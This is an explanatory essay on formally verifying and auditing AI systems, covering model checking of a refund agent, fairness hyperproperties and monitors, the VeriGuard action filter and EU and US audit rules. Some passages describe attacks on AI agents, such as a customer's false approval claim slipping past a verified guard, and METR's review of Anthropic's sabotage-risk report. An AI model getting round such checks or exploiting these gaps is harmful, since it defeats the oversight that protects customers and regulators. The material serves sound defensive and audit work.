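If nothing happens, the customer chooses again. Let x be the highest chance that an unapproved refund eventually occurs. Then:

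x = max(0.002 + 0.498x, 0.01 + 0.49x)

Each option adds the chance of a violation now to the chance that nothing happens and a violation comes later. A program can solve the equation by starting with x = 0, computing the right-hand side, and using each result as the next x. The results are 1%, 1.49%, 1.73% and so on, approaching 0.01/0.51, or about 1.96%. The agent therefore breaks the 1% limit, although no single step has a risk above 1%. If every customer waited patiently, the figure would be about 0.4%.

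Small changes in the probabilities can change the answer a lot. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the model checker Storm on a children's game in which players roll a die and try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With the best strategy, they win 63% of the time. If the probability of each face of the die can be anywhere from 5/36 to 7/36, instead of exactly 1/6, their chance of winning ranges from 43% to 80%. Similarly, if the shop knows only that the risk from a pressing customer is between 0.5% and 1.5% per step, the total risk is between 0.99% and 2.9%, and the shop can't tell whether the agent meets the limit.

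In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) asked a language model what it would do in every state it could reach, so they didn't have to estimate the agent's behaviour. They then gave the resulting model to Storm. In one task, the agent crosses a frozen lake of 16 squares, some of them holes, and often slips sideways. Four of the five small language models tested had a 96% to 98% chance of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a program trained by reinforcement learning.

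The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had no chance of falling in, but it could never complete the task, because it could reach only four squares and the shortest route to the goal covers seven.

Even for this tiny lake, the method took more than four hours with one reasoning model. It also works only if the language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and ignores earlier steps. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds to meet the first condition. A customer-service agent doesn't meet the second because it responds to the whole conversation so far, so almost every conversation would be a new state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) instead models the generated text itself as a random process, but the number of possible texts also grows exponentially with their length.

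### What a car ought to do

Model checkers can also help examine the rules themselves. In *Towards a Digital Highway Code*, Alves and Schwammberger (2022) plan to use one to find conflicts between traffic rules, such as the one between a ban on passing a red light and a green arrow that allows a turn. But rules that don't conflict can still have unwanted consequences.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, looked for such consequences in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Intel's Mobileye division proposed RSS as a set of rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. The rules include "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken".

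The analysis uses a deontic logic in which every possible future has a value. Each action rules out some of these futures. One action dominates another if it leads to better results whatever the other drivers do. "The car ought to see to it that A" means that every action not dominated by another guarantees A.

Suppose a car is stuck behind a slower one and can either stay there or overtake in the oncoming lane. Staying is better in every future because it rules out a head-on collision, so the car ought to stay in its lane. If it pulls out anyway, it returns to its lane in the best futures from that moment, so it ought to return. The logic can therefore derive a duty to return after the car has broken its duty to stay, which can't be derived from the formula G(in_lane).

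In a longer version, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, give an algorithm to check whether a car's controller has a particular duty:

1. For each action available now, compute the best and worst values of all runs that begin with it.
2. Discard any action whose best value is below another action's worst value.
3. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run that begins with one of the remaining actions satisfies A.

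If every such run does, the controller has the duty. It might still choose a worse action, so this doesn't show that it will fulfil the duty.

The unwanted consequence is that RSS, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret it, allows a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents in which it would be involved. But if it brakes repeatedly, the car behind it may have to brake too, and a third car may run into that one. On their interpretation, RSS allows the first car not to refrain from bringing about such an accident. In their logic, if the car could have refrained, not refraining is the same as bringing the accident about.

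A careful reader might have noticed this gap without formal logic, because the duty covers only a car's own accidents. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also left out two of the six rules as too vague. One says that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. Read broadly, that rule would cover the braking example.

The first formula for the right-of-way rule prohibited a car from proceeding unless everyone else had given way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and can't stop, the formula can be satisfied only if the others give way. The car would then have a duty to make them do so, although it has no control over them. The replacement formula only forbids a car to proceed without right of way.

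Researchers also checked a published controller for motorway driving. It had no duty to avoid all collisions, because no action it took could guarantee that a reckless driver wouldn't hit it. In a modified version where yielding had a high value, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step when entering the motorway. When they changed the values so that refusing to yield was also optimal, this duty disappeared, and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. In this logic, what the car ought to do therefore depends on the values the designer assigned, and may differ from what the law requires.

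### Testing without a complete model

Without a complete model of a language model or a busy street, a company has to run the system and look for violations. Signal temporal logic (STL) can guide this search because it can measure how close a run came to breaking a rule. This number, called the run's robustness, is positive if the run satisfies the rule with room to spare and negative if it breaks the rule.

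For the delivery robot that must slow down near people, the rule is:

G(distance < 2 → F[0, 1 s] speed < 0.5)

The robustness of "speed < 0.5" is 0.5 minus the speed. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. G takes the lowest value over all moments, and F takes the highest within its time limit. At each moment, the robustness of this rule is therefore the higher of two numbers: the distance minus 2, and the highest value of 0.5 minus the speed over the next second.

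Suppose a person steps out 1.2 metres from the robot, and its lowest speed in the next second is 0.4 metres per second. The two numbers are −0.8 and 0.1, so the robustness at that moment is 0.1. In a second test, the robot starts faster and slows only to 0.48 metres per second, so the robustness is 0.02. Both runs comply, but the second is closer to a violation, so the search program tries higher starting speeds or a wet floor. If the robot then slows only to 0.6 metres per second, the robustness is −0.1 and the program has found a violation. Engineers call this search falsification.

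One weakness of the method is that its numbers mix metres with metres per second, so engineers have to choose a sensible scale for each. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist under conditions it never tried. The method also gives little help with the refund rule, because a supervisor's approval has no intermediate degrees.

Random sampling works for any rule that a monitor can check on a completed run. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) contrasts Storm, which computes a probability on the whole model, with simulation, which only estimates it from samples. Estimates from sampling can still come with a bound.

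If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n when n is large. After 300 clean runs, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule in at most 1% of runs. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean runs. The ten random runs in Xavier and colleagues' test could rule out only violation rates above about 26%.

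"95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. A single violation in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If the shop tests only polite customers, the result will be little evidence of how the system handles those who press for money, and even less of how it handles an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works. The monitor must also recognise every violation, and the shop must restart the count if it changes the language model.

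### Proving a small program around the model

A company can also verify the program that decides which of a language model's actions to allow, rather than the model itself. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both this program and the conditions it must satisfy. The system asks the user about ambiguities, tests the program, and passes it to a verifier called Nagini, which tries to prove that whenever the program's inputs meet the preconditions, its result meets the postconditions.

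For the shop, the program could take two inputs: the refund amount and whether the supervisor has approved it. The postcondition could require that the program allow a refund only if the supervisor has approved it and the amount is at most $42. If the language model wrote "or" instead of "and" in the program, the verifier could return an unapproved refund of $10 as a counterexample, and the language model would try again. A successful proof covers every possible amount, not just the few that tests would check.

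VeriGuard reduced the success rate of attacks to zero on Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on AI agents. When Miculicich and colleagues added the system's parts one at a time, the average success rate fell from 53.5% to about 10% with the generated program alone. It reached zero before they added formal verification, so this result isn't evidence for the value of the proof. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, though the agents usually completed fewer of their tasks with it.

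A correct program can still make wrong decisions if its inputs or conditions are wrong. On Mind2Web-SC, a test of rules for web agents, VeriGuard with GPT-4.1 stopped every forbidden action, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were allowed by the rules. Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to check whether the generated conditions match the user's intent. The inputs can also be wrong, because a language model extracts them from the agent's data. If it reads a customer's claim that "my refund was approved" as a real approval, the program will allow the refund even though the proof is valid.

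### When the world differs from the model

Critics of formal verification object that a proof applies only to the model, which may not match the real world. The refund agent's software might contain a path that the model lacks, or a supervisor might never answer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists inaccurate formal models among the weaknesses of current methods for verifying agents' plans.

Defenders reply that a company can state the assumptions behind a proof and monitor them in operation. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies workflows before deployment under stated assumptions. If a proof assumes that the agent only makes the transitions in the model, a monitor can report any other transition. Xavier and colleagues use the same automata to check a workflow in advance and to monitor it later. They also warn that some frameworks can change the workflow while it runs, and it then has to be verified again.

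Probabilities are harder to monitor because the shop might need several hundred cases to notice that a risk of 1% has become 2%. AgentGuard, one of the systems covered in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, builds a model of the agent from its behaviour during operation, so the model can change when the behaviour does.

This reply works well for written assumptions that can be checked against a log, though the alarm may still come too late to stop a refund. If the labelling function marks a customer's claim as the supervisor's approval, the proof and the monitor will both rely on that false label. Someone has to compare the log with the supervisor's own records to find the error.

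## Which rules cannot be checked one log at a time?

Suppose the shop starts offering loans for large purchases and uses an AI model to decide on the applications. Anna and Ben apply in the same week, and both have a credit score of 3 on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Step | Anna's log | Ben's log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She applies with a score of 3 | He applies with a score of 3 |
| 1 | The model checks her credit record | The model checks his credit record |
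| 2 | It approves the loan | It rejects the loan |
| 3 | It sends a contract | It sends its reasons |

Each log satisfies the rules one might write for a single application, such as "no decision before a credit check" and "every rejected applicant eventually gets reasons". The unequal treatment appears only when someone compares the two logs.

No LTL formula can check whether a lender treats applicants with the same score equally. A correct formula would have to accept Anna's log, because the lender might approve everyone with a score of 3, and Ben's log, because the lender might reject them all. But each log is checked separately, so the formula would also accept a lender that produced both logs, even though that lender treated Anna and Ben differently.

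### Formulas about pairs of logs

A rule about a set of traces taken together is a hyperproperty. An ordinary property corresponds to the set of traces that satisfy it, and a hyperproperty corresponds to a set of such sets. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, describes HyperLTL, a logic from 2014 that adds quantifiers over traces to LTL. "∀π" means "for every trace π", and "∃π" means "there is a trace π such that". The equal-treatment rule could be:

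∀π. ∀π′. same_score(π, π′) → G(not (approved(π) and rejected(π′)))

Here *same_score* compares the scores at step 0, and *approved* or *rejected* stays true once the model has decided. The two quantifiers cover every pair of logs in both orders. The formula fails at step 2 when π is Anna's log and π′ is Ben's.

The temporal operators move through both logs together, and Finkbeiner notes that on finite traces the comparison stops at the end of the shorter one. If Ben's log ended with his rejection at step 2 and Anna got her approval at step 4, the formula would hold because the comparison would stop before step 4. The shop can prevent this by repeating the last step of the shorter log until both logs have the same length.

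A monitor that compared every pair would make about 50 million comparisons for 10,000 applications. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a shortcut for some rules. If all traces must agree on something, the monitor can store the first trace and compare each new one with it. The shop's monitor would need to store only one decided application for each of the four scores.

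Whether a rule needs more than one log also depends on how the shop divides its records. If it kept a single log for all loans, Anna and Ben would both be in it, and a formula of first-order temporal logic could compare them. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) treat the whole stream of applicants as one trace. One of their tests looks for two people from different groups who had the same score but got different decisions within the last ten steps. The monitor can't run this test if the scores are hidden.

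### Individuals, groups and secrets

Rules of this sort differ in what they compare, and therefore in the data that a check needs.

| Kind of rule | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison between individuals | Applicants with the same score get the same decision | Each decision and every fact that may justify a difference |
| Rates across groups | The model approves men and women equally often | The group and decision of many applicants |
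| Secrecy | A reply does not reveal whether the shop suspects the customer of fraud | Replies to the same request with different hidden data |

The first two kinds can conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in group A have a score of at least 3, and 40 of 100 in group B do. A lender that approves exactly these people satisfies the equal-treatment rule, but it approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. A lender that approves a random half of each group has equal approval rates but treats people with the same score differently.

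Fairness rules can also compare groups in several ways. Demographic parity measures the difference between the groups' approval rates, which is 40 percentage points for the first lender. Disparate impact measures their ratio. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay. If those are exactly the people with a score of at least 3, the first lender approves all of them in both groups and passes this test. But a real lender would struggle to run the test, because the lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. All three measures also require the lender to know each applicant's group, which privacy law may discourage it from recording.

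Secrecy rules concern what someone could infer from an output. Suppose the shop's customer-service agent can see an internal fraud flag. Two customers ask where their parcels are. The agent tells one that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday and asks the other to phone the shop. Neither reply mentions the flag, but if the agent asks only flagged customers to phone, the second reply reveals that the customer is flagged.

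One standard secrecy rule, observational determinism, requires the same public input to produce the same output, whatever the hidden data:

∀π. ∀π′. same_request(π, π′) → G(reply(π) ↔ reply(π′))

A language model that varies its wording at random would break this rule without revealing anything. A weaker rule, noninference, requires that for every run there is another with the same request and reply but no flag:

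∀π. ∃π′. G(not flag(π′) and (request(π) ↔ request(π′)) and (reply(π) ↔ reply(π′)))

Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate noninference with a messaging app whose visible behaviour should also be possible with an empty address book. For a language model, noninference may be too weak. If the agent asks one unflagged customer in a million to phone, the rule can hold even though the request is strong evidence of a flag. A tester would have to compare how often each reply occurs with and without the flag.

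Real customers rarely differ only in their fraud flags, so ordinary logs are a poor source for this comparison. Running the same request twice and changing only the flag works better. The same method can test the loan model, for example by resubmitting Ben's application with only his sex changed.

### What finitely many logs can settle

When the number of logs has no fixed limit, what a monitor can conclude depends largely on the rule's quantifiers. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that a monitor can never confirm a rule with only "for every" quantifiers, unless the rule is trivially true, because the next log might violate it. However, a monitor can often refute such a rule. For example, Anna's and Ben's logs together violate the equal-treatment rule, and no later logs can change that.

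The two logs refute the rule because the part of the formula after the quantifiers is a safety property. If the rule were instead F approved(π) ↔ F approved(π′), the two logs wouldn't refute it, since the model might still approve Ben's loan later.

Logs can confirm a rule with only "there is" quantifiers but cannot refute it. For example, one approval confirms that "some applicant gets a loan", but no number of rejections refutes it.

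Most rules that combine "for every" with "there is", such as noninference, can be neither confirmed nor refuted from the logs collected so far. If the agent has never asked an unflagged customer to phone, it may still do so later and supply the missing match. Even if every reply so far has a match, a later reply may not have one.

Any of these rules can be checked if the number of logs is limited. For example, an auditor who has every completed application from 2026 can determine whether that set follows the rule. That may be all the auditor wants to know about equal treatment, but it isn't enough for secrecy, because a secrecy rule covers every reply the agent could have given, including those it never gave.

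If the shop has a mathematical model of its system, it can check a rule that uses only "for every" quantifiers against all possible runs. It joins two copies of the model and gives the result to an ordinary model checker, which searches for a pair of runs that breaks the rule.

### Estimating a rate as cases arrive

HyperLTL has no operator for rates, so checking group fairness requires statistics. Henzinger and colleagues write fairness rules as arithmetic on probabilities, such as the chance of approval in group A minus the chance in group B. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) uses RTLola, a language for specifying computations on streams of data.

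To estimate the difference in approval rates, Henzinger and colleagues' monitor in effect pairs one applicant from each group. A pair counts as 1 if only the applicant from A gets a loan, −1 if only the one from B does, and 0 otherwise. The average over n pairs is the estimate. With 95% confidence, its error is at most:

√(2 ln 40 / n) ≈ 2.72/√n

Suppose the model approves 62% of group A and 54% of group B throughout, so the estimated difference is always 0.08. The table shows how the interval around this estimate narrows. The last column uses a second formula from the same paper, which I explain below the table.

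| Pairs | 95% interval at one chosen moment | 95% interval for all moments together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.19 to 0.35 | −0.50 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | −0.01 to 0.17 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.14 |

The interval after 1,000 pairs includes zero, so the monitor can't rule out equal treatment of the groups at that point, but it can after 10,000. The formula gives wide intervals because it holds for any number of pairs and any approval rates. The usual large-sample approximation would give an interval of about 0.04 to 0.12 after 1,000 pairs, which already excludes zero.

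The last column matters if the shop checks the monitor after every decision and raises an alarm the first time the interval excludes zero. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness* that an interval that is right 95% of the time at each moment will almost surely be wrong at some moment if the monitor runs forever. The wider intervals have a 95% chance of being right at all moments at once.

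Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated lending and college admissions, where they knew the true values. The intervals, averaged over ten runs, stayed centred on those values, and an update took between 13 and 54 microseconds on average.

The results were much worse when the monitor could not observe the full state of the system. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the monitor would have needed about a trillion observations to estimate demographic parity to within an error of 0.1. After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval around it still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. The main reason was a very pessimistic bound on how long the starting state keeps affecting the system. A tighter bound would help a lot, but justifying one requires enough knowledge of the system.

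All these intervals assume that the underlying probabilities stay the same. Cano and colleagues distinguish the approval rate so far from the long-run rate. A monitor can compute the rate so far exactly, as a running average. It can't estimate the long-run rate without some assumption about how the system changes, because a lender that has rejected everyone so far might approve everyone starting tomorrow.

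### Correcting decisions to keep the rates equal

A monitor can also intervene. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a program called a shield between a model and its final decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the applicant's group, the model's recommendation and a penalty for overriding it. The shield keeps the difference between the groups' actual approval rates below a limit at the end of a fixed number of decisions, and is designed to minimize the expected total penalty.

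The shield plans its decisions by working backwards from the end. It assigns an infinite penalty to any final result that exceeds the limit, then calculates at each earlier point whether accepting or overriding the recommendation has the lower expected penalty. For demographic parity, the calculation stays manageable because the shield only has to count the applicants and approvals in each group. It also needs a forecast of future applicants and recommendations, but a bad forecast only increases the penalty from interventions.

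In tests on several classifiers, the shielded decisions met the limit in every run with a fixed end. When the limit applied at regular intervals, such as every quarter, most runs met it. In that case, the guarantee depends on having enough applicants from each group in each period.

The shield can create the unequal treatment that the HyperLTL rule forbids. Suppose the shop allows approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points over 20 applicants, ten from each group. The model has approved six of ten in group A and four of nine in group B, and recommends rejecting the last applicant from B. Rejection would make the final rates 60% and 40%, so the shield has to approve the loan. Another applicant from B with the same score may have been rejected the day before. A rule against using group membership in decisions would also forbid this correction.

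### A deontic temporal logic for AI ethics

Priya T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, propose to check fairness and explainability by combining the deontic operators for obligation and permission with temporal ones. Their axioms include:

- An ethical system is always fair: ethical → G fair
- A system that is not fair is biased, and a biased system is not ethical.
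- Fairness on the training data does not guarantee fairness in use.
- A system that keeps learning eventually loses its bias.
- An ethical system is transparent.
- A system with an added explanation tool is ethical.

The third is a good reason to monitor a system after its release. Others assume what a check should establish. The first and last together imply that any system with an added explanation tool is fair forever, which is false of real systems.

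Priya T.V. and Rao applied the logic to a set of loan decisions and to data from COMPAS, a criminal justice tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They wrote five properties for each dataset and checked them with the solver Z3. The COMPAS data failed three and the loan data failed two. The researchers stress that these results illustrate their method and are not claims about deployed systems.

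The results are weak evidence of bias even in the data, because of how the propositions were defined. "The system considers sensitive attributes" is true of a COMPAS defendant if the data list the person as African-American, and of a loan applicant if the applicant is a woman. Neither fact shows whether the system used that information.

One COMPAS property requires the system to assess people without using sensitive attributes. The encoding shown with its proof omits the obligation operator and uses "the system performs an assessment" to mean that the data record the person as having reoffended. The formula therefore requires every defendant who is not African-American to be recorded as having reoffended, however fair the risk scores are.

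Some of the successes are equally uninformative. The loan system must "approve or not approve" each application, which any system does. It must also allow rejected applicants to appeal, but the encoding marks every rejected applicant as having an appeal. The temporal operators also add little to the checks, because the program copies each person's data unchanged to every point in time.

The most useful property is close to the equal-treatment rule. It requires the same decision for any two loan applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. The loan data failed it, and the paper attributes this to a disparity between men and women. But the formula doesn't include gender, so two similar men who received different decisions could have caused the failure. A lender that applies the same cutoff to everyone could also fail. If scores within five points count as similar, approving an applicant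 with a score of 650 and rejecting one with 649 and the same income would violate the property.

The formal step added little to what a simple comparison of approval rates for men and women with similar finances could have shown about bias. With confidence intervals, that comparison would have indicated the size of any gap. The solver reports only whether a formula holds for everyone, so it gives the same result for one exception as for a thousand. Writing out the definitions did help readers see exactly what the program checked.

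## Who may audit an AI product, and what must it show them?

The shop could run all of these checks on its own refund agent and loan model, but customers, courts and regulators may not trust its results. Other auditors need access to the records, and they differ in what entitles them to it and in who pays them.

| Auditor | Source of its authority | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It controls the system, and a law may require it to assess itself | The developer |
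| The business that deploys the product | It holds its own logs, and its contract may entitle it to information from the developer | The business |
| A hired outside firm | A contract with the company it audits | The audited company |
| An accredited body | A public authority has approved it to make assessments that a law requires | The audited company |
| A public authority | Legislation | Taxpayers, though offenders may have to cover some costs |
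| Researchers and affected people | Usually only what is open to everyone, plus a right to complain | Funders, or the people themselves |

Outsiders still see little of what happens inside the companies that develop the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer shares more, it usually negotiates a separate contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published.

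### Which parts of the AI Act apply in December 2026?

The EU's AI Act applies its duties on logs and assessments only to high-risk systems, and the refund agent probably isn't one. In their study of compliance tools, Tao and colleagues treat an online shop's chatbot as subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. The Act does list systems that assess people's creditworthiness, such as the loan model, as high-risk.

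Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as lending, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

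| Provision | Duty or power | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI | In effect |
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Postponed |
| Articles 19 and 26 | Developers and deployers must keep these logs for at least six months | Postponed |
| Article 43 | Determines who assesses a high-risk system before release | In effect, but the duty to undergo an assessment is postponed |
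| Article 74 | Authorities can see documentation, data and sometimes source code | In effect, but the requirements they would check are postponed |
| Article 75a | The EU's AI Office can demand access and appoint outside auditors | In effect for the systems it supervises |

The amending law postpones only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the requirements for those systems. Articles 43 and 74 are outside those sections, so they are not postponed. If an authority asked for the loan model's source code today, none of the high-risk requirements would be in effect to check the code against.

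Some high-risk systems may never have to comply, because the duties won't cover systems already on the market when the duties take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. If the shop launches its loan model in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it may never have to keep the logs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

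### Would the required logs be enough?

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires the logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and letting the deployer monitor its operation. It lists specific entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention approvals, payments or tool calls.

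Suppose the refund agent did count as high-risk. Its log would probably include refunds, but the supervisor might approve them in a separate program, and the courier's invoices and payments might appear only in the shop's accounts. If so, a monitor that read only the log would report every refund as a violation, and the invoice rule would hold trivially because the log would contain no invoices. An auditor would therefore need records from several systems whose clocks agree.

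Checking the equal-treatment rule for the loan model requires each applicant's score and decision. A sensible developer would log both, but Article 12 doesn't list them. Comparing groups also requires data such as ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows companies to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must delete it afterwards. The article doesn't require deployers to look for bias.

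The retention period is another problem. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires developers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the aai-institute's guide to record-keeping.

Suppose the shop deletes every entry after exactly six months. A supervisor approves a refund on 1 May and the agent issues it on 3 May. On 2 November, the log still contains the refund but not the approval, so a monitor reports a violation that never happened. With the invoice rule, a monitor can miss a real violation, because deleting an unpaid invoice removes the evidence that the agent failed to pay it.

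The shop could avoid both errors by keeping all the records of a case until some time after the case closes. It could also use progression, storing the remaining formula when it deletes old entries so that a monitor can continue from there and reach the right verdict. But the auditor then has to trust the shop's labels for the deleted entries, because nobody can check them any longer.

### Self-assessment or a notified body

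The AI Act calls an accredited assessor a notified body. Most high-risk systems in Annex III don't need one. Under Article 43, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, developers of all these systems except biometric ones follow a procedure called internal control, in which they examine their own quality management and technical documentation and declare that the system complies. The shop could therefore assess its loan model itself if it had developed it.

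The developer of a biometric system can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law). Otherwise it must use a notified body. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, which may involve an outside body. The amending law clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself make an outside assessment compulsory.

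The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a notified body to examine the developer's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. The body can see the training and test data where necessary, and can run its own tests if the developer's tests don't satisfy it. If all other reasonable means fail, it can also request access to the trained model and its parameters. This is much more access than a hired firm can count on, but the Act requires such an examination for few systems.

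Notified bodies must also state which technologies they are competent to assess. The amending law gives them a list of codes, with one for generative AI and another for "other emerging AI technologies", including agents.

### What authorities can demand

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act. *Article 74* gives them full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to its training, validation and test data, as far as their task requires. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally the financial supervisor.

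The logs matter more than the source code for checking temporal rules. Article 21, in AGORA's copy of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), requires developers to give the automatically generated logs under their control to an authority that makes a reasoned request. This duty is also postponed until December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. A model company that sells its own customer-service agent would normally answer to the AI Office, while a shop that builds an agent on another company's model would answer to a national authority. Under Article 75a, the AI Office can inspect premises and order a company to explain its system and retain data. It can also appoint independent auditors and recover its costs from companies that break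 the law.

A retention order could solve the problem of deleted approvals, but only for events after the order or those still in the log.

The shop may need information from its own supplier. The amended Article 25 requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's developer on the information and technical access the developer needs. If the shop turned a general chatbot into a high-risk system, the chatbot's original developer would also have to provide documentation and access for testing. This second duty does not apply if the original developer has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to specify this.

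These provisions give customers no right to audit the shop, but customers can complain to an authority. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request documentation through the market surveillance authority. Ben, whose loan application the model rejected, would therefore have to persuade one of these institutions to compare his log with Anna's.

### General-purpose models

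Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own tests. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been assessed, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. After release, signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators free access for further research.

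The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies some room to decide that nobody is qualified. The European Union's amending law notes that such codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act.

### Audit commitments in the United States

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The deadlines implement an accord with the Trump administration that Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's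 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls "nonbinding".

The commitments Reuters reported don't specify what the auditors must be allowed to see, what standard they should apply or whether they will publish anything. An auditor who reads a summary once a year and one who can search every internal log would both meet the deadline.

Some state and local laws go further in some respects. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary. The audit compares selection rates between groups, much like the disparate impact measure for loans.

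### What METR saw at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can see a company's unredacted risk report if the company cooperates. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit research group, an unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, along with other material (METR, 2026). Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version. In May, METR (2026) published a similar review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research and development.

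METR published two versions of each review, with an appendix explaining how it carried out the review and how the versions differ. It also promised a further update if Anthropic's public report changed in a way that materially affected METR's opinion.

Readers of the sabotage review can't see the unredacted report, so they have to trust METR's judgement about the parts that Anthropic kept confidential. Those parts could make the risk look higher or lower than it does in the public version.

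A reviewer can reduce this problem by saying how much the hidden evidence matters. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Unlike checking the refund rule, reviewing Anthropic's reports required METR to judge whether an argument supported a claim about rare and possibly unprecedented events. A formula could have helped with parts of the evidence, for example by finding every log in which a model used a password it had not been given, but it could not have shown that the overall risk was low.

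### Does any regime ask for temporal logic?

None of these regimes requires temporal-logic evidence or gives it special status, but none excludes it. The developer of a high-risk system could include its formulas, labelling function and the monitor's verdicts in the technical documentation, and a notified body could run its own monitor on the test logs.

Harmonised standards might give such evidence a clearer role, since a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. A standard could specify which events a log must contain and in what format, so that any auditor could check the log with the same program. But the standards have been delayed, which is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

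The US accord contains one commitment that is close to a formula. By the end of December, the companies are to announce a process for internal controls that ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". If a company listed the systems that each model may use, the commitment could become G(access → authorised). Without such a list, "unexpected" is as hard to check as "appropriate" in the AI Act.

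### Independence and audits on paper

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors must disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit.
- Standard terms of engagement make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor.
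- People who move between an AI company and an auditor, in either direction, have to wait for a period first.
- A separate body oversees the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the US.

They also want new ways of paying auditors that would make auditors less dependent on their clients. Some contributors to the paper belong to organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and might get more business if companies adopted the paper's proposals. That is no reason to dismiss the safeguards, because most of them would restrict auditors.

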